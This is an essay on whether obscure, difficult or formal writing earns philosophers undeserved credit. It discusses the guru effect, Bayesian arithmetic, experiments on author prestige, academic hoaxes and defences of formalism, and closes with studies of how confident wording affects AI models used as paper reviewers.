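In the blog post *Obfuscatory Philosophy as Intellectual Authoritarianism and Cowardice*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) lists three illegitimate benefits of obscure writing for philosophers whom the public takes seriously. Such philosophers intimidate readers and so gain authority they haven't earned. They can dismiss any criticism as a misinterpretation, because their view has no definite form. They also fascinate readers who enjoy puzzles, and so get more attention than their ideas deserve. The benefits reinforce one another, since a critic who finds a real mistake can be told that she has failed to solve the puzzle.

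He calls this cowardice because plain claims can turn out to be false and plain arguments bad. The benefit of avoiding criticism is separate from the guru effect. A journal referee who is unimpressed by a paper may still write a milder report if he has to guess what the author meant before he can state his objection. Obscurity could therefore raise a paper's score even if no one thinks the paper is profound.

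Schwitzgebel doubts that many philosophers set out to be obscure. He suggests that their audiences train them to be, by refuting or ignoring what they write clearly and praising what is foggy and suggestive. An obscure style can develop this way without any plan to deceive. The alternative, that authors do it knowingly, rests on stories such as the one Davies repeats, in which Michel Foucault tells the philosopher John Searle that a quarter of one's writing must be incomprehensible nonsense for French philosophers to take it seriously. Davies took the story from a book by Daniel Dennett, who was repeating Searle's account, so it is weak evidence even about Foucault.

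An exchange under Schwitzgebel's post illustrates how admiration affects judgements of clarity. The post named Nietzsche, Hume and David Lewis among philosophy's great prose stylists, and a reader objected that Nietzsche isn't clear at all. Schwitzgebel conceded that Nietzsche is sometimes deliberately obscure, and said he had listed him "almost reflexively" because he liked his prose. When he reposted the piece years later, he replaced Nietzsche with Mozi and Descartes.

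Elster calls a school of thought obscurantist if one can say in advance that its work is unlikely to produce anything of value, whether or not its writing is obscure. He suspects that such schools survive because of a mental "click" of satisfaction. We feel it when we find the cause of something, but also when we notice a resemblance, see that somebody benefits, or think of a cause that *could* have been responsible. We then mistake these other clicks for a sign that we have found the cause.

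Elster's examples of the soft, literary kind are mostly readable. He quotes Edward Said's interpretation of *Mansfield Park*, in which Sir Thomas Bertram restores order at home just as he supposedly does on his plantation in Antigua. Said argues that nothing in the novel contradicts this, and Elster replies that nothing supports it either. The resemblance is satisfying, and that may be enough to persuade a reader. His main example of the hard, mathematical kind is the economic model in which people make calculations that fill pages of appendices and take years of professional training to learn. If Elster is right about clicks, a reader could follow every line of such a model and be satisfied with a possible cause of some behaviour, without asking whether real people could behave that way.

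A specialist who understands everything can still overrate a text, so deference can't be the whole explanation for hard obscurantism. It would explain only why readers who can't follow the mathematics accept it. Elster offers the click as a hypothesis, and admits that his article is "long on assertions and short on arguments". But the hypothesis fits the finding that readers gave a circular explanation more credit when it mentioned the frontal lobe, since the mention also gave them something that looked like a cause.

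### How obscurity can stop being a sign of depth

It may be reasonable to take obscurity as a sign of depth if deep texts are obscure more often than shallow ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of philosophy texts are deep, and that 60% of the deep texts and 30% of the shallow ones are obscure. Of every 1,000 texts, 120 would be deep and obscure, and 240 would be shallow and obscure. Learning that a text is obscure would then raise the chance that it is deep from 20% to 33% (120 of 360), though the text would still probably be shallow.

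If d is the share of texts that are deep, the general formula is:

P(deep | obscure) = 0.6d / (0.6d + 0.3(1 − d))

Now suppose the reader trusts the author and expects 70% of the author's texts to be deep. Putting d = 0.7 into the formula gives 0.42/0.51, or 82%. Her trust and the text's obscurity both raise her estimate that the text is deep, and she makes no mistake in relying on either.

But shallow authors can learn to write obscurely. Suppose 60% of their texts are now obscure too. Of 1,000 texts, 120 are still obscure and deep, but 480 are now obscure and shallow. The chance that an obscure text is deep is therefore 120 out of 600, or 20%, the same chance the reader started with.

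| Author | How often shallow texts are obscure | Chance of depth before reading | Chance if the text is obscure | Chance if the text is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 30% | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Trusted | 30% | 70% | 82% | 57% |
| Unknown | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Trusted | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A reader who learned the rule when it worked and still uses it will overrate obscure texts and underrate clear ones. She expects 200 of the 600 obscure texts to be deep, but only 120 are. She expects 50 of the 400 clear texts to be deep, but 80 are. Underrating clear texts hurts authors who have something to say and say it plainly, and it gives them a reason to write less plainly.

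Schopenhauer made a similar complaint about German philosophy after Kant. In a passage quoted in Leiter Reports' *Schopenhauer on Kant, obscurity, and Hegel* (2015), he says the worst result of Kant's occasional obscurity was that it set an example whose faults were easy to imitate. In his account, Kant had taught the public that an obscure text can have a meaning, and writers with nothing to say took advantage of this. Schopenhauer is not a neutral witness, since he had Hegel in mind and hated him.

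The same arithmetic shows why readers are wrong to automatically blame themselves when they cannot follow a text. It is easier to do in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. In the original example, obscurity doubles the odds that a text is deep, because deep texts are twice as likely as shallow ones to be obscure. Suppose that a competent reader who works hard on an obscure text finds a worthwhile meaning half the time if it is deep, and never if it is shallow. A failed attempt should then halve the odds. For the trusted author, the chance of depth should fall from 82% back to 70%, cancelling the increase from obscurity. A second failure, if independent of the first, should lower it to 54%, but a reader who blames herself each time stays at 82%.

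A reader who blames herself for not understanding a text is sometimes right. Someone with no training in physics will fail to understand good and worthless papers on quantum field theory equally often, so her failure isn't evidence of a paper's quality. Self-blame is a mistake when the reader has the training and time the text requires, as most people who study a famous philosopher for years do.

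Suppose that each person who reads a book and recommends it doubles the odds that it is deep. Ten independent recommendations would raise the probability from 20% to more than 99%. If nine of the ten people are only repeating the first, the odds should double just once, which gives 33%. A reader who treats all ten recommendations as independent will be almost certain that the book is deep when it probably isn't.

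In these examples, obscurity helps an unknown author about as much as a trusted one, adding 13 points for the first and 12 for the second. But Sperber claims that it helps gurus and harms everyone else, which requires readers to interpret obscurity differently depending on the author. Suppose they think that unknown authors are often simply muddled, so that 75% of shallow texts by unknown authors are obscure, against 60% of deep ones. Obscurity then lowers the chance that an unknown author's text is deep from 20% to about 17%. If readers rule out muddle for the trusted author, the chance that his text is deep still rises to 82%. The guru effect seems to arise mainly because an author's reputation leads readers to dismiss the most likely innocent explanation for bad writing.

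Nobody knows the real percentages. To find out, someone would have to judge how deep each text is without being influenced by its obscurity, and the guru effect makes that difficult.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Everyone accepts things they don't understand. Most people believe that E = mc² and that antibiotics can cure pneumonia, though few could explain either. Anyone who accepted only what they could follow would have to give up most of science and medicine. Even Elster, who says he has no first-hand competence in statistics, relies for that part of his attack on the statistician David Freedman, whom he calls an acknowledged master. He thinks one influential study of the death penalty is wrong, "but that is a second-hand opinion that has no particular weight".

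So the guru effect must involve more than believing an authority one doesn't understand. Physicists agree about what E = mc² means, so a layperson who defers to them accepts a definite claim that others have checked. Lacan's interpreters, by contrast, disagree about his central terms, so anyone who defers to them has no definite claim to accept. Buekens and Boudry report that his followers take the variety of readings as proof of his richness. Elster, who deferred to Freedman, could also partly check him, since some of the mistakes Freedman found were so elementary that Elster could see them himself.

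A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested measuring the difference by scoring texts on three traits. A text's obscurity would depend on how few people claim to understand it and how little those people agree about what it says. Its authoritarianism would depend on how often its defenders answer criticism by appealing to authority, and its cowardice on how few of its claims could be shown to be wrong. The obscurity score seems the most useful, because few people should claim to understand difficult but definite work, but those who do should largely agree about what it says. Buekens and Boudry cite Donald Davidson as a philosopher who is often called difficult but seldom obscure, so he would be a good test case. Agreement isn't a perfect test, though, because disciples who learned their interpretation from the same teacher will agree whether or not it is in the text.

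### Experiments on who is speaking

In the largest relevant experiment, *The Einstein effect*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2021) showed nonsense to 10,195 people in 24 countries and attributed it either to a scientist or to a spiritual guru. People rated the nonsense 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale when it came from the scientist (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79), and the scientist was rated more credible in every country. The researchers had expected religious people to prefer the guru and non-religious people the scientist, with no overall difference. Religious people favoured the scientist less strongly, by about 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, but even the highly religious generally found the scientist's nonsense more credible.

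This is good evidence for one link in Sperber's account, that trust in the source raises the judged quality of meaningless statements. It doesn't test the guru effect as a whole, because every statement was nonsense, and a clear statement by the scientist might have scored even higher. The experiment also had no anonymous version, so it can't show whether the scientist's name raised ratings or the guru's lowered them.

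Hoogeveen and colleagues also recorded how long people spent on each statement, which bears on Sperber's idea that readers work harder for an author they trust. The median time was 28.3 seconds for the scientist and 27.0 for the guru. The difference was probably real but tiny, about 0.06 standard deviations, and people remembered the scientist's words no better. They gave the scientist more credit with hardly any more effort, which suggests that trust can raise ratings directly, without the long search for meaning that Sperber, Buekens and Boudry describe. But this was an online task that took half a minute, and participants had not spent years studying the author.

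In the best-known real case, the journal *Social Text* published a hoax in 1996, a deliberately nonsensical paper about physics and culture by the physicist Alan Sokal. Sokal was writing about his own field for editors in another, and his conclusions matched what many in their field already believed. Because several of these explanations fit, the case can't show which of them mattered, or whether the editors would have liked a clear paper better.

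A full test would compare a clear and an obscure text, each attributed to a trusted author and to an unknown one. Under the guru effect, obscurity should raise the trusted author's ratings and lower the unknown author's. Oppenheimer's experiment with two translations of Descartes had this design and showed no sign of this pattern, but it was too small to settle the matter.

Eriksson cites a 2012 working paper by R. Willer of Berkeley, *The effect of author's status on the evaluation of unintelligible texts*, among studies showing that cues such as an author's prestige affect how people judge research. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Its title suggests that Willer, like Hoogeveen and colleagues, varied the author and kept the text unintelligible. If so, the study also lacks a comparison with a clear text.

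## Do philosophers reward difficulty and formalism, and are they wrong to?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which philosophers rate both a plain version of an argument and a version with added symbols, jargon or difficult prose. The claim that philosophers overrate such work rests on indirect evidence, mainly from experiments on mathematicians, experiments on how philosophers judge moral cases, and hoaxes. Several philosophers argue that rewarding difficulty or formalism is often right.

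### The nearest experiments

The closest tests on experts come from mathematics. *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* reports three experiments in which research mathematicians and undergraduates rated how persuasive they found mathematical arguments. In some situations, both groups rated an argument higher when it was attributed to an expert mathematician than when it was anonymous. The proposed explanation is that a name matters only when readers already doubt the mathematics. Mathematicians can often remove that doubt by working through the proof, but philosophers rarely have a proof that settles the matter. If the explanation is right, names may influence philosophers even more. The experiments did not test whether the way an argument is written affects its rating.

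In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed research mathematicians and successful undergraduates a picture supporting a mathematical claim, with or without a passage of text describing it. Both groups found the argument significantly more persuasive with the text. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that mathematicians are wary of relying on pictures, and that a description in words makes them less so. The text may also have helped readers see what the picture showed, in which case the argument deserved its higher ratings, so the study shows that presentation affects how experts judge an argument but not that it biases them.

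Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion and theologians to rate arguments for theism, and found that their ratings were related to their religious commitments. Those commitments may have biased the ratings, but some of the raters may believe in God because they find the arguments strong. Her survey did not compare different ways of writing the same argument.

### Does philosophical training help?

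Evaluating arguments for a living may not make people better at ignoring what is irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups moral cases in different orders. The order shifted the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

For their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, somebody flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's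 path or dropping a person there through a trapdoor. Across all participants, people rated the switch case 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 7 is "extremely morally bad".

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under the safe programme.

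| Group | Judgement | One presentation | The other presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Prefer the gamble | 79% when the options count deaths | 32% when they count lives saved |
| Non-philosophers | Prefer the gamble | 83% when the options count deaths | 43% when they count lives saved |
| Professors specialising in ethics | Rate both trolley cases the same | 26% when the switch case comes first | 56% when it comes second |
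| All other philosophers | Rate both trolley cases the same | 42% when the switch case comes first | 52% when it comes second |

The philosophers were about as susceptible to wording and order as everyone else. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage for philosophers. The ethics specialists seem to have been more susceptible to order than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be chance. Neither familiarity with the cases nor claimed expertise on them made a detectable difference.

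Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still suspect that some level of expertise protects people, though they couldn't find such a level. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the effect of order on philosophers.

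One can defend the philosophers' answers. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make the safe option more attractive in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had an equally strong effect in the second disaster case, but the effect there was weaker. They also think that experts who knew these puzzles would have understood the intended meaning.

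The study is good evidence that a philosophical education doesn't make people immune to irrelevant features of a text. But the participants gave quick verdicts on moral cases, whereas a referee spends hours on an argument. And philosophers who are swayed by wording could as easily prefer plain prose to obscure prose.

Philosophers also have relevant strengths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than comparison groups on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. Most philosophers have also studied some logic, so a line of quantifiers is unlikely to intimidate them. In the neuroscience experiments, knowledge of neuroscience seemed to be what protected people. If knowledge of the field also protects philosophers, they should be more vulnerable to a probability model or a claim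 about quantum physics than to a logical formula, but nobody has tested this.

### What journals publish

Sven Ove Hansson's *Formalization in Philosophy* (2000) calls formalised philosophy an endangered speciality, which would be surprising if symbols were an easy route to publication. Fletcher, Knobe, Wheeler and Woodcock (2021) found that between the late 2000s and the late 2010s, the share of philosophy papers using logical methods stayed about the same, while the share using probability roughly tripled.

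These counts measure how much formalism philosophers use, not whether they overrate it. Probability may have become more common because it suits the questions philosophers now ask, because more of them learned it, or because it impressed referees. A count of published papers can't distinguish these explanations. To find a bias, a researcher would also need the rejected papers and an independent judgement of their quality.

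Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, notes that analytic philosophers sometimes use notation lightly, to set out the form of an argument, and sometimes centrally, as when a theorem is a key premise. An argument fails without a theorem that serves as a premise, but it usually loses nothing if a formula that repeats the previous sentence is deleted. Only the repeated formula could count as irrelevant formalism, and a simple count of papers containing symbols doesn't separate it from the theorem.

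### What a successful hoax shows

Critics of obscure philosophy more often point to hoaxes. In 2016, the journal *Badiou Studies* retracted a paper on gender by "Benedetta Tripodi", whom the philosophers Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse had invented. The journal is devoted to the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who holds that set theory, the mathematics of collections, is the true theory of being. The paper used many of his terms, and claimed that feminism's real subject was a "many" that one refers to negatively through the "count-as-one".

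Huneman and Barberousse told Retraction Watch (*Philosophy journal spoofed, retracts hoax article*, 2016) that words in this kind of writing work as "tags", echoing the master's expressions without any clear meaning of their own. They also claimed that Badiou's mixture of mathematics and metaphysics impresses mainly scholars who know neither subject well. Their claim resembles Eriksson's finding that an irrelevant equation impressed people without mathematical training, but they didn't test it. A spokesperson for the journal said that the hoax paper had gone through peer review, and blamed underfunding, time pressure and the experimental nature of the issue.

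The hoax shows that at least one peer-reviewed philosophy journal could publish a paper designed to make no sense, but not that the obscurity helped the paper get accepted. The editors might have accepted a clear paper on the same theme just as readily, because they liked its politics or needed articles for the issue. Huneman and Barberousse would have had to also submit a clear version, preferably to many similar journals, to tell these explanations apart.

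What a hoax shows also depends on how many journals the hoaxer tried. Suppose a careful journal accepts a nonsensical paper 2% of the time. A hoaxer who sends one to 30 careful journals has a 45% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.98³⁰). If he reports only the acceptance, readers will think he has exposed a careless journal. Huneman and Barberousse seem to have targeted *Badiou Studies* specifically, so this objection is weaker against their hoax.

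James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian submitted 20 fake papers over ten months to journals in fields such as gender studies. According to the New Statesman (2018), seven had been accepted and four published by the time the hoax came out. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023) that all of their early submissions failed, and that they did better when they tried less prestigious journals, rewrote papers on the advice of reviewers, or made up data. Believing invented data has little to do with obscure prose. The hoaxers also submitted no sincere papers for comparison, so nobody knows whether seven out of 20 is unusually high for those journals.

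An accepted hoax may still be a good paper. *On latest academic hoax* (2018) describes a hypothetical young-Earth creationist who gets an article into a biology journal by imitating mainstream biology. We would conclude that he had written a good argument he didn't believe, not that biology was corrupt. So a hoaxer has to show that the paper is bad, not just that he didn't mean it.

Levy applies similar reasoning to Sokal's hoax in *Social Text*. The journal did not use peer review at the time. Its editors probably couldn't follow the details of the article, but the main ideas were clear enough. Levy thinks the editors had good reason to take a real physicist seriously when he endorsed those ideas. If Levy is right, the hoax mostly shows that an expert can deceive editors by lying about his own field.

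### Levy's defence of trust

Levy uses these cases to argue more broadly that readers *should* let context affect how good an argument seems to them. Every ambitious text has gaps and can be read in more than one way. A reader who trusts the author will treat a gap as a detail to fill in later, while one who doesn't will treat it as a fatal flaw. Levy calls the willingness to assume that a text is coherent and worth the effort "intellectual charity". He thinks small differences in charity often decide whether a paper is rejected or given a chance to be revised.

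He thinks it is rational to give more charity to some texts than others. Nobody has time to read every paper as carefully as a difficult page of Hegel, so readers need signs of which texts are worth the effort, such as the author's record and the journal. Notation can be a sign too, as Sperber had also argued. An author who states an argument exactly, in equations, exposes it to refutation by readers who can check them. Even readers who can't check them therefore have evidence that the author has some expertise and expects the argument to hold up.

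Levy's main example is Jason Stanley's book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, which grew out of a paper that three of the four most prestigious philosophy journals had rejected. Stanley noticed that his book later became the fifth most cited work since 2000 in those four journals. Some philosophers take this as evidence that peer review doesn't track quality. Levy replies that readers of the book had evidence the referees lacked, including its publication by Oxford University Press and its influence on other philosophers. He says he hasn't read the book but is very confident that it is excellent.

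Levy opposes making referees more suspicious in response to hoaxes. A referee looking for signs of a hoax will find them everywhere, since almost any odd phrase, footnote or surprising conclusion could be one, and each sign found makes the next seem more likely. People are also bad at detecting deception, so the extra suspicion would catch few hoaxes and lead referees to reject many sincere papers, especially those with counterintuitive or politically controversial conclusions. Levy thinks that as long as hoaxes are rare, suspicion would do more damage than they do.

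His argument about hoaxes seems right. But his defence of relying on cues is much less convincing when the reader is a referee, because other people use the referee's verdict as evidence. If a referee approves a paper because of its author's reputation, readers who know that reputation will count it twice, once directly and once through the referee's approval, as if the two were independent evidence.

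Notation raises the same problem even when the referee doesn't know who the author is. An equation is a good sign because an expert could catch a mistake in it, but in peer review the referee is supposed to be that expert. If she gives the equation credit because somebody could check it, and readers trust it because she approved it, perhaps nobody has checked it.

Levy thinks it is rational to read a well-known author more charitably, but he accepts that fairness could justify hiding a paper's author from editors and referees. The double counting is another reason to do so, because readers learn more from a verdict that is independent of the author's reputation.

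Levy also uses "rational" in a limited sense. For him, a rational reader responds properly to the evidence in light of what she already believes, which can still lead her further from the truth. So even if he is right that it is rational to trust symbols, philosophers may still overrate papers that contain them. He says it is an empirical question when prestige is a reliable sign of quality, and the same must be true of notation and difficulty.

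### What formalism is for

Formal methods make claims easier to refute, which is a better defence of them than that they signal expertise. Timothy Williamson gives the best-known version of this defence in *Must do better* (2006). He argues that philosophers know more about truth and realism than they did 40 years earlier because they learned to state their ideas with great logical precision, and that they should borrow more of their method from mathematics. He thinks precision takes courage because precise claims are easier to refute than vague ones, and that when the standards for a good argument are unclear, its success depends on the approval of powerful people. Symbols can intimidate outsiders, but they make it easier for readers who understand them to challenge an authority.

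*Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025) summarises Timothy Williamson's position as a preference for precision and rigour over depth and profundity, and for formal models whose predictions philosophers can test. The paper supports this method as one fruitful way of doing philosophy among others.

Formalising an argument can help a philosopher even if the formulas are left out of the paper. In the argument about lying, the premise that it is wrong to use a person as a tool becomes ∀x(Tx → Wx), which plainly covers every act that does so, including taking a taxi. An author who wrote this formula in a draft might have noticed the problem and added "merely", although the formula adds nothing to the finished text.

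Formalising also makes people ask questions they would otherwise skip. *Formalization is a rationality technique*, a forum post, takes an argument that gives two separate reasons for the same conclusion and replaces its content with letters. The whole argument fails only if both reasons fail:

P(argument wrong) = P(first reason wrong) × P(second reason wrong, given that the first is wrong)

Suppose I think each reason has a 30% chance of being wrong. If I multiply the two numbers, I get a 9% chance that both are wrong. But if both reasons depend on the same doubtful assumption, the second might have a 60% chance of being wrong once the first has failed, which raises the chance that both are wrong to 18%. The formula doesn't supply these numbers, but it prompts me to check whether the reasons share a weakness. The post also warns that turning an argument into letters involves choices, and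 that someone else might find a different structure in the same text.

A valid proof can leave its disputed premise unsupported. Here is a simplified version of an argument for God's existence that the philosopher Alvin Plantinga made famous. In it, g stands for "God exists", □ for "it is necessary that" and ◇ for "it is possible that".

1. □(g → □g). Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.
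2. ◇g. It is possible that God exists.
3. So ◇□g. It is possible that God exists necessarily.
4. So □g, because in a standard logic of necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
5. So g. God exists.

Every step is valid, and premise 2 sounds very modest. But an atheist can accept premise 1 and continue differently:

1. □(g → □g), as before.
2. ◇¬g. It is possible that God does not exist.
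3. So ¬□g. God does not exist necessarily.
4. So ¬g, by premise 1. God does not exist.

This proof is valid too. Logic alone can't decide between the two proofs, because they differ only over which possibility to accept, and that was the original disagreement. Philosophers say that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens, meaning that where one person accepts a premise and draws the conclusion, another denies the conclusion and rejects the premise.

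The symbols in the first proof are relevant because they show that, for anyone who accepts premise 1, "God possibly exists" is not a small concession but already commits them to the conclusion. But a referee who scored the proof higher for its rigour would have to do the same for the atheist's proof. And a reader who concludes that logic has proved God's existence is making a mistake much like those that "mathiness" encourages, because the proof establishes only what follows from its premises.

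Defenders of formal methods know about this danger. Hansson criticises the enigmatic style common in philosophical logic, and wants logicians to discuss openly how their models relate to the ideas that motivated them. Ormond, in *Philosophy and Rigour*, grants that formalism keeps inferences sound and makes criticism more focused, but warns of "cargo-cult philosophising", in which philosophers adopt the notation of the physical sciences without the experiments and other activities that give it a point.

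### When a text has to be difficult

One argument for difficult prose is that some subjects can't be made simple without distorting them. Høeg's *In defence of obfuscation* argues that language can represent reality only imperfectly, and that precise writing sometimes has to reproduce the incoherence and uncertainty of what it describes. Similarly, *On the Law of Clarity*, in The Philosophical Salon, argues that requiring a student to write a perfectly clear essay on nursing ethics also suggests that ethical problems are themselves clear and always have a solution. Wittgenstein gave a different reason in the preface to the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he said he didn't want his writing to spare other people the trouble of thinking.

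Høeg's argument is weaker than it seems, because a description of something uncertain needn't be uncertain itself. "There is a 40% chance of rain" is a clear sentence, and an author can say plainly that a moral problem has no good solution. A novel may convey confusion better by being confusing, but a philosophical paper usually has to support a claim, and readers can't tell whether it succeeds until they know what the claim is. Wittgenstein's reason is stronger, because readers may learn more from working something out for themselves, though the difficulty helps only if there is something to work out.

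Levy also questions whether critics of difficult philosophers are qualified to judge them. In 1992, a group of philosophers signed a letter urging the University of Cambridge not to give Jacques Derrida an honorary degree. Levy doubts that many of them knew Derrida's work well enough to judge it, since philosophical traditions differ so much that an expert in one may be a layperson in another. Perhaps readers learn little about the structure of language from Derrida but come to see the world differently. If so, a low rating from an analytic philosopher is weak evidence against him. A drawback of this defence is that only people immersed in a tradition can judge it, and they have the most invested in its value.

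### Can anyone say it more clearly?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed a way to tell necessary difficulty from empty difficulty. In his twenties he read a great deal of French Marxism, mostly by followers of Louis Althusser, and struggled to understand it. He later said that when he did extract an idea, the effort made him think it more important than it was. Effort justification would predict this, though it is only one man's recollection.

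A text fails Cohen's test if it is unclear and can't be made clear without becoming unrecognisable. Difficult writers who have something to say pass, because a patient reader can restate their claims clearly. The test doesn't depend on the author's sincerity, and Cohen didn't accuse the French Marxists of being insincere.

Cohen's test is harder to apply. His main example of a sentence that fails it came from Étienne Balibar, a student of Althusser's, and described dialectic as a form of explanation adapted to the role of class struggle in history. Harry Frankfurt, who had no special background in this kind of Marxism, found a plain meaning in it: dialectical explanations are supposed to be especially good at showing how class struggle has shaped history. Levy concludes that Cohen failed to find a meaning because he had lost respect for the school and no longer read it charitably.

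But a charitable reader can also find meaning where there is none. Pennycook and colleagues use "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" as an example of a pseudo-profound statement. Levy suggests it could mean that discovering a hidden meaning might change how we see the beauty of abstract art. That is a sensible idea, but it must be Levy's, because a computer put the sentence together at random. So when a charitable reader makes sense of a philosopher's sentence, that doesn't show that the philosopher meant anything by it.

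Cohen requires the clear version to be recognisable. Someone who knew Balibar's original would probably recognise Frankfurt's paraphrase, because it keeps the main terms and the relation between them. Levy's reading of the buzzwords, by contrast, is one of many that would fit equally well. Measuring how far readers agree about what a text says, as suggested under Schwitzgebel's post, would also help to tell the two cases apart.

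Cohen also gives a quicker test, credited to Arthur Brown, of whether adding or removing a "not" makes the sentence more or less plausible. If it makes no difference, the reader hasn't grasped a claim. "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena" seems no more or less plausible than the original. But if Balibar had said that dialectic is *not* suited to explaining class struggle, Marxists would have objected at once, so his sentence passes.

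The test works only for readers with the right background. Most people would find "the universe has ten dimensions" and "the universe does not have ten dimensions" about equally plausible, though a physicist could explain what depends on the answer. Like the longer version, the test can show that a text is unclear to a particular reader. Only repeated failures by well-prepared readers suggest that there is nothing to understand.

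### When an argument feels clear

Clear writing can be overrated too. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen discusses the feeling of clarity, the pleasant sense of having understood something. People can't investigate every question to the end, so they need some way to tell when they have thought enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often rely on this feeling, continuing while they are confused and stopping when the matter seems clear. If so, anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop thinking before they notice what is wrong.

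He explains how this might work by listing what real understanding helps people do: sort things into categories, see connections, come up with new explanations and communicate what they know. A conspiracy theory gives its believers an exaggerated sense of these abilities, because it can explain every event and classify every person as friend or enemy. It is easier to make a theory feel this clear if it doesn't have to be accurate.

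Numbers can have the same effect without anyone intending it. One of Nguyen's examples is the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in a single score. In a talk for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, he argued that overly clear values make it seem that there is nothing left to learn about what matters.

Nguyen argues that the hypothesis fits evidence from psychology, sociology and history, which he says can only make it plausible. It agrees with research on processing fluency, in which people were more likely to believe statements that were easy to read. The philosopher J. D. Trout recommends that scientists largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge a theory by its predictions. Philosophers can't often do that, so they have fewer ways to find out that the feeling has misled them.

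If Nguyen is right, both plain prose and formal proofs can make a weak argument look finished. The plain argument about lying is so easy to read that readers can finish it without thinking of the taxi driver. The five-line proof that God exists feels complete because each step follows from the ones before, even though nobody has defended its second premise. An obscure text is less likely to give readers this feeling early on, but a reader who finally works out a meaning may feel it strongly and stop there. Referees could guard against this by going back to the steps they accepted most easily, which they are least likely to have checked.

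## Do AI models used as judges have the same biases?

An AI judge can read a plain and an altered version of the same paper without remembering the first one, so researchers can run experiments on it that would be hard to run on philosophers. Most of these experiments have used scientific papers. AI reviewers mark down hesitant writing and may favour papers that an AI has written or polished. There is much less evidence that they reward jargon, and nobody seems to have tested whether adding an irrelevant equation raises the scores they give.

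### Confident and hesitant papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewritten versions of 504 ICLR papers to six AI reviewers. Three were commercial models and three (Gemma3, Qwen3 VL and GLM4.7) were models anyone can download. Each reviewer saw one version at a time, wrote a full review and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the scores for the confident and hesitant versions of each paper.

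| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Same score | Average scores (confident, hesitant) | Standard deviation when reviewing one paper repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 | 1.24 |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.52 |
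| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.49 |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1, 5.3 | 0.85 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions by more than chance would explain, but the size of the preference varied a lot. GPT-5.5 usually gave both versions the same score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma3 and GLM4.7, the gap was nearly as large as the usual variation in each model's scores for a single paper. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant version.

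Most of this seems to be a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident rewrites had 0.8, and the hesitant rewrites had 13.6. All six models scored the hesitant versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. When the researchers edited individual sentences, adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores that all three commercial models gave. Removing words that express certainty, such as "clearly", significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

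Penalizing hedging is harder to call a bias than rewarding boasting, because a paper with nine times as many hedges does seem to claim less. But the results and evidence hadn't changed, and a reviewer could have read them. No humans reviewed the rewritten papers, so the study shows that confident wording affects AI reviewers, but not whether it affects them more than it affects people.

An AI judge can match human scores well even if its own scores depend strongly on wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the strongest preference for confident wording, also agreed most closely with ICLR's human reviewers. Its agreement score on the original papers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 between the human reviewers.

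### A richer vocabulary

The other pair of rewrites comes closer to a test of jargon. The "native" versions used a wider and more sophisticated vocabulary than the "non-native" ones. For example, "is challenging" became "is no straightforward matter" in the native version and "is difficult" in the non-native one. Five of the six reviewers gave the native version the higher score slightly more often, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

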